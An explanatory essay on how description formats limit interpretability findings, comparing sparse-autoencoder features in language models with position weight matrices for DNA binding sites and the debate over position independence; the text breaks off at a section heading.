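# How the format used to describe features limits what interpretability can find

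## What is a feature description, and what counts as its format?

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they don't write the rules the trained model follows. Those rules are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers work with summaries, such as a direction in a space of numbers, a page of text excerpts with some words highlighted, or a phrase like "Golden Gate Bridge". Each of these is a format, meaning a fixed form that a description must take, and it determines what the description can express. Geneticists also use a format, a table of scores for the stretches of DNA that a protein binds, and they have long argued about what that table leaves out.

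### Tokens, activations and features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these lists, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a channel that all the layers share. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention carries information from one token's position to another, so the list for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. The list that the network computes at one layer for one token is called an activation, and so is a single number in that list.

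A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Early work on image networks suggested that single neurons might stand for single visual properties, such as red or a vertical edge. In larger networks, many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers now look for patterns across many neurons. Such a pattern is a direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "furriness". The further an activation lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the network registers the input as furry. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent concepts as directions.

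A feature is a property or pattern that a network represents internally and that researchers try to identify, but researchers use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects called features, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace part of the confusion to the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, which is the internal component, and its content, which is what that component stands for. For example, a direction could be a vehicle whose content is the Golden Gate Bridge.

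### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

The usual tool for finding candidate features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write x for the activation and d₁, d₂ and so on for the directions, each of length one. The SAE computes a strength fᵢ(x) for every direction, sets negative strengths to zero, and adds up the results, together with a constant list b:

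x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the strengths, to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Penalising the number of active directions would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues point out that this number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it to determine which way to adjust.

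Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it exactly with strengths 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ. A single direction pointing at (2, 1) also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of about 2.24 and a penalty of about 2.24λ. If the combination is common, the penalty therefore favors giving it its own dictionary entry, whether or not the network uses it as a unit. The objective doesn't measure meaning or what later layers do with the activation. A transcoder has the same sparse structure but learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so it imitates the layer's computation and not only the activations.

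A latent is one unit of an SAE, together with its direction. Many papers call it a feature, but a separate word distinguishes what a tool has found from the property that the network may represent. The best-known latents come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had 33,554,432 latents, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The latents don't capture whatever was in the remaining variance, so descriptions of them leave it out.

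### One latent in three formats

Latent 31164353 in that largest dictionary became famous as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and three formats present it differently.

As a direction, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is a column of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a short account for general readers, describes it as a specific combination of neurons. People can't tell what the numbers mean by reading them, but researchers can compute with them. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents with similar directions and found Alcatraz and the Presidio close by, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further off, and foreign tourist attractions further still. When they held the latent at ten times its maximum strength, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In this format, the latent keeps the same direction in every text, though its strength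 can vary.

A token highlight shows the same latent through text excerpts. The team ranked excerpts by how strongly they activated the latent and displayed examples from the top twenty, shading each token from white to orange by activation strength. One excerpt mentions a huge park right next to the bridge, and another says somebody has to hurry to see it before sunset. The display shows where the latent was active and how strongly, but it doesn't mark tokens that influenced the activation when the latent wasn't active on them.

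The label is "Golden Gate Bridge". A language model usually writes such labels after seeing the highlighted excerpts. Labels make it practical to search a large collection. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website with more than 50 million latents and similar vectors, lets visitors search explanations by meaning. This latent's label is accurate for its strongest activations, almost all of which are on references to the bridge. Weaker activations include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label gives a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the latent is active.

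In Williams and colleagues' terms, the direction describes a vehicle, the label is a proposed description of its content, and the highlighted excerpts are the evidence connecting the two. Any one of these can be faulty even if the others are not.

Researchers can also change the format while keeping the latent and the evidence the same. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a language model excerpts that activate a latent and asked for a description in a small structured language instead of ordinary English. For one latent, the English label was a full sentence about the sequence 54 appearing in years, times and reference numbers, while the structured description was [:symbol 54:]. Across the latents they sampled, structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the two English methods, and were about as accurate on their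 tests.

### DNA, binding sites and motifs

DNA is a chain built from four bases, written A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short stretches of DNA, usually near a gene, and help to switch that gene on or off. A binding site usually covers 6 to 20 base pairs (Levitsky, Vatolina and Raditsa, 2025, *Linking hierarchical classification of transcription factors*). The sites of one factor are similar but not identical. For example, the yeast protein MBP1 most often binds ACGCGT but also binds variants of it (*Dinucleotide Weight Matrices for Predicting Transcription Factor Binding Sites*). The pattern the sites share is called the factor's motif. A factor can have more than one motif, and the Hocomoco database lists 1,443 motifs for 949 human factors. The standard format for a motif is the position weight matrix (PWM), a table with one score for each base at each position.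 A site's score is the sum of the scores for its bases.

### Interaction

A PWM and an SAE reconstruction are both sums. In a PWM, a T at the third position adds the same amount whatever the other bases are; in an SAE, a latent at a given strength adds the same list of numbers whichever other latents are active. A model of this kind is additive. What it cannot hold is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. For two inputs that are each either present (1) or absent (0), and an outcome f, the interaction is

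f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Suppose that f is the sentiment score some model gives to a film review, that the first input is the word "good", and that the second is "not". The scores here are invented for illustration:

| Words present | f | Score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | f(0,0) | 0 |
| "good" | f(1,0) | +2 |
| "not" | f(0,1) | −0.5 |
| "not good" | f(1,1) | −1.5 |

The separate effects add up to +1.5, but the model's score is −1.5. The formula gives −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3, which is the difference between the two. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) uses the same pair of words as an example and counts any non-additive effect as an interaction, including those among more than two inputs.

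An interaction can strengthen a word's effect rather than reverse it, and it can involve words that seem to have no effect on their own. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) measured interactions in a neural network trained on movie reviews. The word "both" strengthened the effect of "inspiring" after it. "Crisp" had a larger effect at the very start of a review, which appeared as an interaction with the opening "A", whose own effect was close to zero.

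The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. If the four outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the formula gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. If we take logarithms of the outcomes first, it gives zero, because 6 is 2 times 3. Geneticists rely on this when they convert base frequencies to log-odds scores, so that they can add the scores instead of multiplying the frequencies.

For a binding site, the inputs are the bases at different positions. When geneticists call a model position-independent, they mean that the positions contribute without interacting. *Correlated Evolution of Positions within Mammalian cis Elements* states this assumption in terms of preferences at individual positions within the site, and calls it a major shortcoming of the PWM. The term does not mean that a motif may lie anywhere in the DNA. Location can be decisive. In the bacterial promoters that *The Mechanistic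 Invariance Test* (2026) examines, two short elements have to sit about 17 bases apart, and certain helper elements bring no benefit when misplaced. A protein could recognise a site whose bases contribute independently and still affect a gene only from one spot. The positions within a site are not interchangeable either, since a PWM can score A high in the first column and low in the fourth.

### Context dependence

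Context dependence means that what a token or feature does changes with the surrounding text. It is looser than interaction, because the context may be a whole passage rather than one other named input. Boggust and colleagues included a context marker in their description language, so a description can match "green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". Templeton and colleagues found subtler cases. One latent responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in code but not to typos in English prose. Another was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined it as addition, but not when it was defined as multiplication.

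The direction format can handle this kind of context dependence. By the middle of the model, attention has brought information about the definition to the position of "bar", so one fixed direction can represent "a function that adds" there. A highlight of the same latent is less informative because it colours the name without showing which earlier line was responsible. The direction format has difficulty when a latent's effect on later layers depends on which other latents are active, because a fixed direction can't represent that dependence.

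### Inexpressible, fragmented or badly fitted

A description can mislead because of its format or because of the way somebody filled the format in, and the remedies differ.

Some things cannot be expressed in a given format, whatever entries are chosen. For example, if every word must have one fixed sentiment score, the score for "not" would have to lower "good" and raise "bad", and no number does both. *Creating PWMs of transcription factors using 3D structure-based computation* notes that DNA sites with interdependent positions need a richer model, which typically needs more training data. *PolySAE* (2026) addresses the same limit in SAEs by adding products of latents to the sum. In one of its examples, latents for "coffee" and "star" together identify Starbucks, which neither identifies alone.

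Other things can be expressed only in fragments. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose activations lie on a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop. An SAE can reconstruct every point on such a loop accurately by using different latents for different stretches of it. The latents together preserve the information, but anyone who inspects them one at a time finds several day detectors and misses the loop that connects them.

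A description is badly fitted when the format could hold a better one but the procedure failed to find it. *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues, 2025) compared PWMs from ten motif-discovery tools, and nearly half of the top-ranking ones came from a single tool, Dimont. All ten tools produced the same kind of table, so the format cannot explain the difference. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in SAEs, which they call absorption. A latent for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a latent for that particular word has taken over part of its direction, which lowers the sparsity penalty by keeping fewer latents active. A linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, can still identify "short" as a word that starts with S, so the SAE missed something that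 one direction could represent. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is arguably badly fitted too, since a slightly longer phrase could have covered the weaker activations.

More than one of these faults can produce the same symptom. When researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the latents reappear. Barez and colleagues list this as a failure mode of SAEs and suggest pooling results over several runs. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is expected if concepts lie on manifolds, because there are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces. If they are right, a more stable training procedure would keep producing the same set of pieces, which would make that set look more definitive than it is.

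## What does a position weight matrix assume, and what can it not express?

A PWM is small enough to work through by hand, so we can prove that it cannot express certain things. *Modeling the specificity of protein-DNA interactions* (Stormo, 2013) dates the first PWM to 1982. The paper's definition does not specify where the scores in the table come from, but most often they come from counting bases in known binding sites.

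### From aligned sites to a score

Lecture slides from the University of Washington give an example with eight sites of three bases each: five copies of ATG, two of GTG and one of TTG. The first step is to line the sites up and count the bases in each column. The first column has five A's, two G's and one T, so the frequencies are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, with zero for C. The second column is all T and the third is all G.

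The next step compares each frequency F with the background frequency P, which is how common that base is in DNA generally. If all four bases are equally common, P is 0.25. The score is the logarithm of the ratio, log₂(F/P), known as the log-odds:

| Base | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | −∞ | −∞ |
| C | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| G | 0 | −∞ | 2 |
| T | −1 | 2 | −∞ |

G scores zero in the first column because it is as common there as in the background. ATG scores 1.32 + 2 + 2 = 5.32, and 2 to the power 5.32 is 40, so under the model, ATG is 40 times as common among binding sites as in random DNA. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the column frequencies, which gives the right frequency for a whole site only if the columns are independent, meaning that the base in one column carries no information about the bases in the others.

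Because of the minus infinities, a single unseen base rules a site out, and eight examples are too few to justify that. The usual remedy is to add a small number, called a pseudocount, to every count. With a pseudocount of 1, C in the first column has a frequency of 1/12 and scores −1.58, which penalizes the site heavily but doesn't rule it out.

The score is also a dot product. Write the sequence as a second table S of the same shape, with a 1 for the base present in each column and 0 everywhere else. Then multiply matching entries of the two tables and add up the results:

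score = W·S = Σ W(b,i) S(b,i)

Here b runs over the bases and i over the positions. For ATG, nine of the twelve products are zero, and the other three are the entries for A, T and G. A linear probe does the same arithmetic on a language model's activations, so a PWM is in effect one direction in a space with four dimensions per position. The resemblance has a historical basis, since the 1982 work, according to Stormo, used a perceptron (a simple early neural network) to distinguish sites where protein production starts in *E. coli* from similar sequences where it does not. The perceptron's training rule is guaranteed to find a separating table if one exists.

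PWMs improved on an even more restrictive format, the consensus sequence, which is a single string such as ACGCGT with some number of mismatches allowed. A PWM can penalise some mismatches much more than others, while a consensus sequence treats them all alike. Stormo points out that any consensus rule can be rewritten as a PWM with a cutoff score, but that a PWM with a cutoff often can't be rewritten as a consensus rule.

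### The score as binding energy

The same table can also represent binding energies if each base contributes a fixed amount. The total energy is then a sum over positions, as the score is. Lower energy means tighter binding, so energies have the opposite sign from scores, and geneticists usually set the energy of the best base in each column to zero.

Stormo describes how Peter von Hippel and a colleague connected the energies to the frequencies. They assumed that evolution keeps any site that binds well enough. Bases that weaken binding will then be rarer among the surviving sites, and a base's energy penalty will be proportional to the logarithm of how much rarer it is than the most common base in its column. In the first column of the example, the penalty is 0 for A, ln(0.625/0.25) = 0.92 for G and ln(0.625/0.125) = 1.61 for T. The University of Washington slides cite a 1994 experiment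 in which log-odds scores correlated at about 80% with measured binding energies.

Neither reading explains why a protein prefers a base. A preference for T could come from hydrogen bonds, from contact with a chemical group found only on T, or from the way T affects the shape of the DNA. Stormo notes that the PWM records the size of the preference whatever the cause.

### Two sites that no matrix can separate

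Suppose a protein binds CG and TA at two neighbouring positions, but not CA or TG. If we collect equal numbers of the two binding sites, C and T each have a frequency of 0.5 in the first column, and G and A each have 0.5 in the second. The matrix entry for each of these is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1, so all four pairs score 2, including CA and TG, which the protein does not bind.

Collecting more sites doesn't help, because the frequencies stay at one half. Nor does choosing the entries in some cleverer way. In every possible PWM,

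score(CG) + score(TA) = score(CA) + score(TG)

because both sides add up the same four entries. If both real sites scored above a cutoff and both false ones below it, the left side would have to be larger than the right. We can raise the entries for C and G until CG stands out, but then TA has the lowest score of the four. This is a fault of the format itself, and the perceptron's guarantee is no use here because there is no separating table to find.

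The interaction formula from the previous section gives the same answer. Let the two inputs be "the first base is C" and "the second base is G", and let the outcome be 1 for binding and 0 for no binding. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, but it would be zero for any sum of separate contributions.

Geneticists have used several versions of this example. Sharon, Lubliner and Segal (2008), in *A Feature-Based Approach to Modeling Protein–DNA Interactions*, took sites with CG or GC in the middle and showed that a PWM also gives high scores to CC and GG. Siebert and Söding (2016), in *Bayesian Markov models consistently outperform PWMs at predicting motifs in nucleotide sequences*, used GATC and GTAC, which a PWM can't distinguish from GTTC and GAAC. These cases are deliberately extreme. *Dinucleotide Weight Matrices for Predicting Transcription Factor Binding Sites* gives another, with AA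 and TT, but adds that correlations this strong are mostly absent from real sites.

Weaker dependencies between positions have plausible physical causes. Siebert and Söding mention that one amino acid in the protein may touch several bases at once, and that neighbouring bases stack on each other and jointly affect the shape of the DNA. Geneticists have argued for decades about how much these effects matter for real proteins.

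### Gaps and binding modes

A PWM also has a fixed number of columns, so it can't describe a site whose parts lie at varying distances from each other. The protein JunD, for example, binds two half-sites, ATGA and TCAT, with either one or two bases between them. When Siebert and Söding's program lined these sites up by the right half, the left half was shifted by one position in some of them. Four columns in a row then contained mixtures of A and T, T and G, G and A, and A and C. If the two kinds of site were equally common, a PWM would give the same score to all 16 combinations of those bases, although only two of them occur in real sites.

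The columns are strongly correlated in this case because the alignment forces sites of two lengths into one grid. The protein needn't have any unusual preference for pairs of bases. Someone who saw only the aligned columns could easily mistake a variable gap for an interaction between positions.

Some proteins also bind in more than one way. MafK works as part of a pair and recognises a pattern of 13 or 14 bases, depending on its partner. A single PWM averages the two patterns and may describe neither well.

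Geneticists can allow for gaps with a hidden Markov model, which generates a site one base at a time and can skip or insert positions with certain probabilities. Mathelier and Wasserman (2013), in *The Next Generation of Transcription Factor Binding Site Prediction*, built such models to handle both variable length and dependence between positions. *Variable structure motifs for transcription factor binding sites* allows a gap of only one base. It also reports trying longer gaps, since sites for the protein Pit1 differ in length by two bases, but those models had too many parameters and fitted noise too easily.

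### What richer formats cost

Most alternatives keep the fixed length and relax the independence assumption. Their cost is easiest to compare by counting how many numbers each needs for a site of ten bases:

| Format | What it can hold | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One PWM | separate effect of each base | 31 |
| Mixture of two PWMs | two binding patterns | 62 |
| PWM plus adjacent pairs | interactions between neighbours | 112 |
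| PWM plus all pairs | interactions between any two positions | 436 |
| Full table | any pattern at all | 1,048,576 |

For a ten-base site, a PWM needs 30 numbers, plus one for the strength of a reference site. Each column needs three numbers rather than four because only the differences between bases matter. A pair of positions has 16 combinations of bases, and the additive model already covers seven of them (the reference and the six single changes), so each pair adds nine new numbers. There are nine adjacent pairs and 45 pairs in all. The count for adjacent pairs follows *Inherent limitations of probabilistic models for protein-DNA binding specificity* (Ruan and Stormo, 2017), which suggests measuring exactly these single and adjacent double variants.

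A model with terms for adjacent pairs can separate CG and TA from CA and TG. But if a fixed base sits between the two positions, the model can't separate CAG and TAA from CAA and TAG. Its terms connect the first position to the middle one and the middle one to the last, so when the middle base is fixed, each term depends on only one of the outer bases. Omidi, Zavolan and colleagues (2017), in *Automated incorporation of pairwise dependency in transcription factor binding site prediction*, consider this a serious limitation because they found that dependence between distant positions is common.

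An all-pairs model removes that limit but has hundreds of parameters to estimate. Santolini, Mora and Hakim (2014), in *A General Pairwise Interaction Model Provides an Accurate Description*, used an energy with one term per base and one per pair of bases. To avoid fitting noise, they added pairs one at a time and penalised each extra parameter. Omidi and colleagues instead averaged over every way of linking the positions into a tree, in which each position except one depends on a single other position. Ten positions allow a hundred million such trees, but a theorem about graphs makes it possible to compute the average with one determinant. Where the data show no dependence, the result reduces to the ordinary PWM.

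A mixture of PWMs handles the CG and TA example by giving each site its own table. It suits proteins with a few distinct binding modes but is clumsy when many positions depend on each other in small ways, because every new combination may need another table. Sharon and colleagues object that a mixture doesn't represent the dependencies explicitly. In *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013), an earlier version of the paper by Santolini and colleagues, pairwise models performed better than mixtures. Few interactions were significant, and most of those were between neighbouring bases.

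The full table is a k-mer table, which gives a separate score to every possible string of k bases, where k is the length of the site. Omidi and colleagues point out that a million entries is far more than the number of sites one protein has in a genome, so counting natural sites can't fill the table. Laboratory measurements of synthetic DNA can come closer, and Ruan and Stormo accept that with enough accurate data, one could use the table instead of a model. But the table would still be more sensitive to measurement error. Each of its entries depends on measurements of a single sequence, while a PWM entry draws on every measured sequence with a given base at a given position, so errors in individual measurements tend to cancel. Shorter k-mers make the table smaller (there are only 4,096 strings of six bases), but it then can't capture dependence between bases too far apart to fall in the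 same string.

A dozen sites can be enough for a reasonable PWM, but even modest extensions need far more data. If each base may depend on the two before it, the model needs 48 numbers per position, and Siebert and Söding estimate that it takes about 4,800 sequences to determine them to within 10%. Their method starts from the simpler model and departs from it only where there are enough examples. When each base depends on the one before, the simpler estimate counts as 20 imaginary observations. If a particular preceding base occurs five times in the data, those occurrences get a fifth of the weight, and if it occurs 180 times, they get nine tenths.

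The counts in the table are also worst cases, because a model needn't include every possible pair. Sharon and colleagues let a model contain whichever features the data support, such as "C at position 2 and G at position 3", each with its own weight. Two such features would be enough to represent CG and TA, but they are difficult to find. Sharon and colleagues' program tests which pairs occur more often than expected by chance, then penalises the total size of the weights, much as the training of a sparse autoencoder penalises the total strength of its latents. FeatureREDUCE, the software presented in *Building accurate sequence-to-affinity models*, also adds up contributions from sequence features, in its case to the binding energy.

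These feature models are still sums. Stormo points out that the formula W·S also applies when S records pairs of bases as well as single ones. A model can therefore be additive in its features without being additive in the individual bases, so describing a model as additive is incomplete unless we specify what it adds.

### Additive on which scale?

We also need to know what quantity the parts add up to. The energy of binding is hard to observe directly in a cell. What matters for a gene is how much of the time the protein occupies the site, and occupancy depends on the energy E through a curve:

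occupancy = 1/(1 + exp(E − μ))

Here μ is the logarithm of the protein's concentration, and E is in units of thermal energy. When E equals μ, the protein occupies the site half the time. More protein raises μ and therefore the occupancy, which can never exceed 1.

Take a site where E − μ is −4, and two mutations that each add exactly 2 to the energy. The right-hand column gives the same site with much less protein present, so that E − μ starts at +4 instead:

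| Site | Occupancy, high concentration | Occupancy, low concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| One mutation | 0.88 | 0.0025 |
| Both mutations | 0.50 | 0.00034 |

At high concentration, either mutation alone lowers occupancy by 0.10. If the losses added up, occupancy with both mutations would be 0.78, but it is 0.50. The interaction is 0.50 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.98 = −0.28 on the occupancy scale and 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 on the energy scale. The protein nearly saturates the original site, so one mutation has little effect, but it leaves the site less saturated, so the second lowers occupancy more. At low concentration, each mutation divides occupancy by about seven whether or not the other is present, so the changes in log occupancy add up almost exactly. A log-odds PWM built from bound sequences relies on this low-concentration behaviour.

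Ruan and Stormo simulated proteins whose binding energies were perfectly additive. For one protein, changing a C to an A lowered the occupancy of the best site from 0.95 to 0.79. The same change in a site that already had a weaker base at another position lowered it from 0.62 to 0.23. The energy difference was 1.69 units in both cases, but an analyst who worked only with binding probabilities would wrongly conclude that the two positions interact.

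In the simulations, high concentration also moves the frequencies in each column of the PWM towards 0.25, by different amounts in different columns, so the PWM can rank sites in the wrong order. Ruan and Stormo measured this with the square of the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, and averaged it over 100 simulated proteins with eight-base sites. When they built the PWM from every possible site, weighted by how often the protein binds it, the average for the strongest 1% of sites was 1.000 at low concentration and 0.970 at high concentration. When they built it from an unweighted list of the strongest 1%, which is often what geneticists have, the average was 0.840 at every concentration.

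Those ranking errors come from how the table's entries were fitted, not from the independence assumption or the table's shape. The simulated proteins satisfied the assumption, and their energies fit into a table of the same size. Adding up those energies would rank every site correctly, because occupancy always falls as energy rises. Predicting the actual occupancy also requires the saturation curve, which multiplying column frequencies leaves out. Because the simulations assumed additive energies, they can't show whether real proteins have them.

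A counterargument for sites found in genomes comes from work by Erik van Nimwegen, cited in *Dinucleotide Weight Matrices*. He assumed only that functional sites bind more strongly on average than random DNA and otherwise vary as freely as possible. Under that assumption, additive energies produce independent columns, so correlated columns probably mean that the energies interact. Which argument applies depends on how the sequences entered the sample. In a binding experiment, they enter in proportion to occupancy, so saturation can create correlations. In a genome, the sequences present depend on what evolution selected for, which is harder to establish.

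Changing the scale can't explain away every interaction, however. In the occupancy example, each mutation always weakens binding, and only the size of its effect varies. In the CG and TA example, changing C to T weakens binding when the next base is G and strengthens it when the next base is A. If binding always rises, or always falls, with an additive score, the next base can't reverse the direction of a mutation's effect. A reversal that holds up under repeated measurement therefore rules out a PWM on any such scale, while a difference in size could come from saturation.

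## Did the independence assumption mislead researchers about how proteins bind DNA?

The independence assumption reduced accuracy only slightly for most of the proteins that geneticists have tested. It did mislead them about some proteins, but many of the failures they first blamed on the assumption came from PWMs fitted badly to good data. Geneticists took about two decades to sort this out, because an inadequate format and a bad fit can both make a PWM miss sites that the protein binds. Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity when a direction or a label fails, and the tests that geneticists used to resolve it don't depend on anything specific to DNA.

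### Real interactions, small errors

In 2001, Man and Stormo measured how tightly Mnt, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria, binds DNA with each of the 16 possible pairs of bases at two neighbouring positions. The effect of one base on binding depended on the other. A year later, Bulyk, Johnson and Church reported the same kind of dependence for the mouse protein Zif268, which they tested on all 64 combinations of three bases.

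Benos, Bulyk and Stormo then analyzed both sets of measurements in *Additivity in protein-DNA interactions* (2002). They compared several statistical methods, including multiple regression, and found that additivity did not fit perfectly but was usually a very good approximation.

This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because an interaction can be real but have little effect on the accuracy of an additive prediction. Suppose that two mutations weaken binding by 2.0 and 3.0 units of energy on their own, and by 4.6 units together. The interaction is −0.4, which an experiment accurate to 0.05 units would easily detect, but the additive prediction of 5.0 is off by less than 10%. We would expect interactions to be small because proteins recognise DNA largely through hydrogen bonds, and changing one base pair mostly alters the bonds near it.

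An additive model can also lose accuracy when it has to cover a wider range of cases. *Quantitative analysis of EGR proteins binding to DNA* (Liu and Stormo, 2005) tested six variants of a protein from the same family as Zif268 against six variants of its binding site. Additive models worked well when either the protein or the site was held fixed. They were less accurate for all 36 combinations together, because the effect of a change in the DNA depended partly on which protein was binding. Adding just three parameters improved the fit significantly. A PWM mostly avoids this problem because it describes one version of a protein, but a geneticist who reused it for a mutated version would run into it.

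### A survey of 104 mouse proteins

These studies covered very few proteins. The protein binding microarray (PBM) made larger surveys possible. It is a slide covered with short pieces of double-stranded DNA, called probes, which together contain every possible sequence of ten bases. Researchers apply a tagged protein to the slide, add a labelled antibody that sticks to the tag, and measure the signal from each probe.

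Badis and colleagues (2009) tested 104 mouse proteins in this way, each on two arrays with different probes. Their program, Seed-and-Wobble, began with the eight-base pattern that the protein seemed to prefer most, tried every other base at each position, and turned the results into a PWM. The program then looked for a secondary motif among strongly bound sequences that the first PWM explained poorly. It found a clear one for 41 proteins, which the team sorted by hand into four groups:

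| Apparent reason for a secondary motif | Proteins |
|---|---|
| Positions depend on each other | 19 |
| Parts of the site lie at varying distances | 1 |
| Both of these | 16 |
| The protein binds in entirely different ways | 5 |

The protein Myb, for example, preferred AACCGTCA and AACTGCCA, which differ at two positions with a G between them. If Myb binds both better than AACCGCCA and AACTGTCA, this is the CG and TA problem with a fixed base in between. Neither a PWM nor a model with terms for adjacent pairs would then be able to rank the four sites correctly.

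Other cases are less clear. Estrogen-related receptor alpha, for example, bound CAAGGTCA and AGGGGTCA but not CAGGGTCA or CGGGGTCA. A PWM can reproduce all four results by giving A a high score in the first and third columns, even though the pattern looks like an interaction between positions. This PWM also predicts that the protein binds AAAGGTCA, so measuring binding to that sequence would test the PWM explanation.

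The team also predicted binding from weighted combinations of PWMs that several programs had produced. For 89 of the 104 proteins, a combination did better than any single PWM. Taken at face value, these results meant the standard format was inadequate for most of the proteins surveyed.

### The same data, fitted again

*Quantitative analysis demonstrates most transcription factors require only simple models of specificity* (Zhao and Stormo, 2011) argued that most of the apparent complexity came from how the models were fitted. Badis and colleagues had built PWMs with three programs, and each program was the best for some proteins, so none could be relied on to find the best possible PWM. Researchers needed to find out how well the best PWM would perform before giving up on simple models.

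Zhao and Stormo wrote a program, BEEML-PBM, based on a physical model of the experiment. A probe's signal depends on how well the protein binds, the background signal, the site's position along the probe, and the bases around the site. The program first estimates the background and position effects, then searches for the binding energies that best predict the signals. It predicts each signal from the occupancy of the whole probe, to account for the bases around the site.

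The earlier analysis had instead estimated a separate value for each of the 32,896 possible eight-base patterns, counting a pattern and its reverse complement (the same stretch of DNA read from the other strand) as one. That amounts to a k-mer table, which is more sensitive to measurement error than a PWM.

Zhao and Stormo fitted their PWMs on one array and tested them on the other to check that they weren't just fitting noise. The arrays had different probes, so they compared the median signal of all the probes that contained each eight-base pattern. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. For the protein Plagl1, the original primary PWM had an R² of 0.47 and the refitted one had 0.91. Both are single PWMs, so the format can't explain the difference.

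The refitted PWMs did better than the original primary PWMs for all 104 proteins. For the 41 proteins with secondary motifs, one refitted PWM usually did at least as well as the original primary and secondary PWMs combined.

Badis and colleagues had used a second laboratory technique to confirm that six proteins bind their secondary motifs. But a protein can bind two different sequences through a single motif. The refitted PWM for one of the six, Foxj3, has the consensus AAACA, which occurs in both the primary test sequence, GTAAACAA, and the secondary one, CAAAACAA, so a single short motif would predict both results. The original PWMs were usually longer than the refitted ones, which made some pairs of sites look more different than they were for protein binding.

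The same question applies to *Curated collection of yeast transcription factor DNA binding specificity data*, which reports two distinct motifs for 39 of 150 yeast proteins. For five of the 39, one motif is a full site and the other is half of it. The paper acknowledges that Seed-and-Wobble might have produced the half-sites as an artefact. They could also be real, since some proteins bind DNA both singly and in pairs.

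Refitting did not produce an adequate PWM for every protein. Hnf4a, a protein that regulates genes in the liver, binds sequences containing GGGTCA and others containing GGTCCA. No PWM can score both highly without also scoring GGGCCA or GGTTCA highly. Zhao and Stormo agreed that one PWM was clearly not enough for Hnf4a.

### How good could a perfect model be?

An R² of 0.6 may be poor or excellent, depending on how noisy the experiment is. Zhao and Stormo therefore compared each PWM's fit with the agreement between the two arrays, which they treated as the variation a model could be expected to explain. By this standard, a single PWM explained more than 90% of the reproducible variation for 34 of the 41 proteins.

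Some PWMs scored above 100%, which Zhao and Stormo thought was probably because the two experiments used different amounts of protein. Random noise could also have this effect. Suppose that 90% of the variation on each array is real and 10% is noise. The R² between the arrays is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because both contain noise. A perfect model contains none, so its R² with either array is 0.90, which gives it a score of 111%. A PWM that scored 90% would have an R² of 0.73, or 81% of what a perfect model could achieve. Agreement between replicates is a better yardstick than an R² of 1, but it can overstate how accurate a model is.

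Morris, Bulyk and Hughes, who co-wrote the mouse survey, replied that the case for simple models was not yet settled. One reason for caution is that a secondary motif can be real and still have little effect on R². For example, if 100 of the 32,896 patterns have a signal of 10, another 100 have a signal of 3, and the rest have none, a model that predicts zero for the second 100 and is right about all the others still has an R² of 0.92. Many of the secondary motifs in the survey were bound more weakly than the primary ones, so a high overall R² does not rule them out.

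The survey team also found evidence in cells. Some stretches of the genome that Hnf4a occupies contain none of its primary patterns. The secondary patterns were more common in these stretches than in randomly chosen DNA, which suggests that they can attract the protein on their own. A geneticist who scanned the genome for the primary motif alone would miss such sites. The results for a second protein, Bcl6, were similar.

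The refit therefore undermined the claim that PWMs fail for a large share of proteins, but it didn't show that every secondary motif was an artefact.

### A contest on the mouse data

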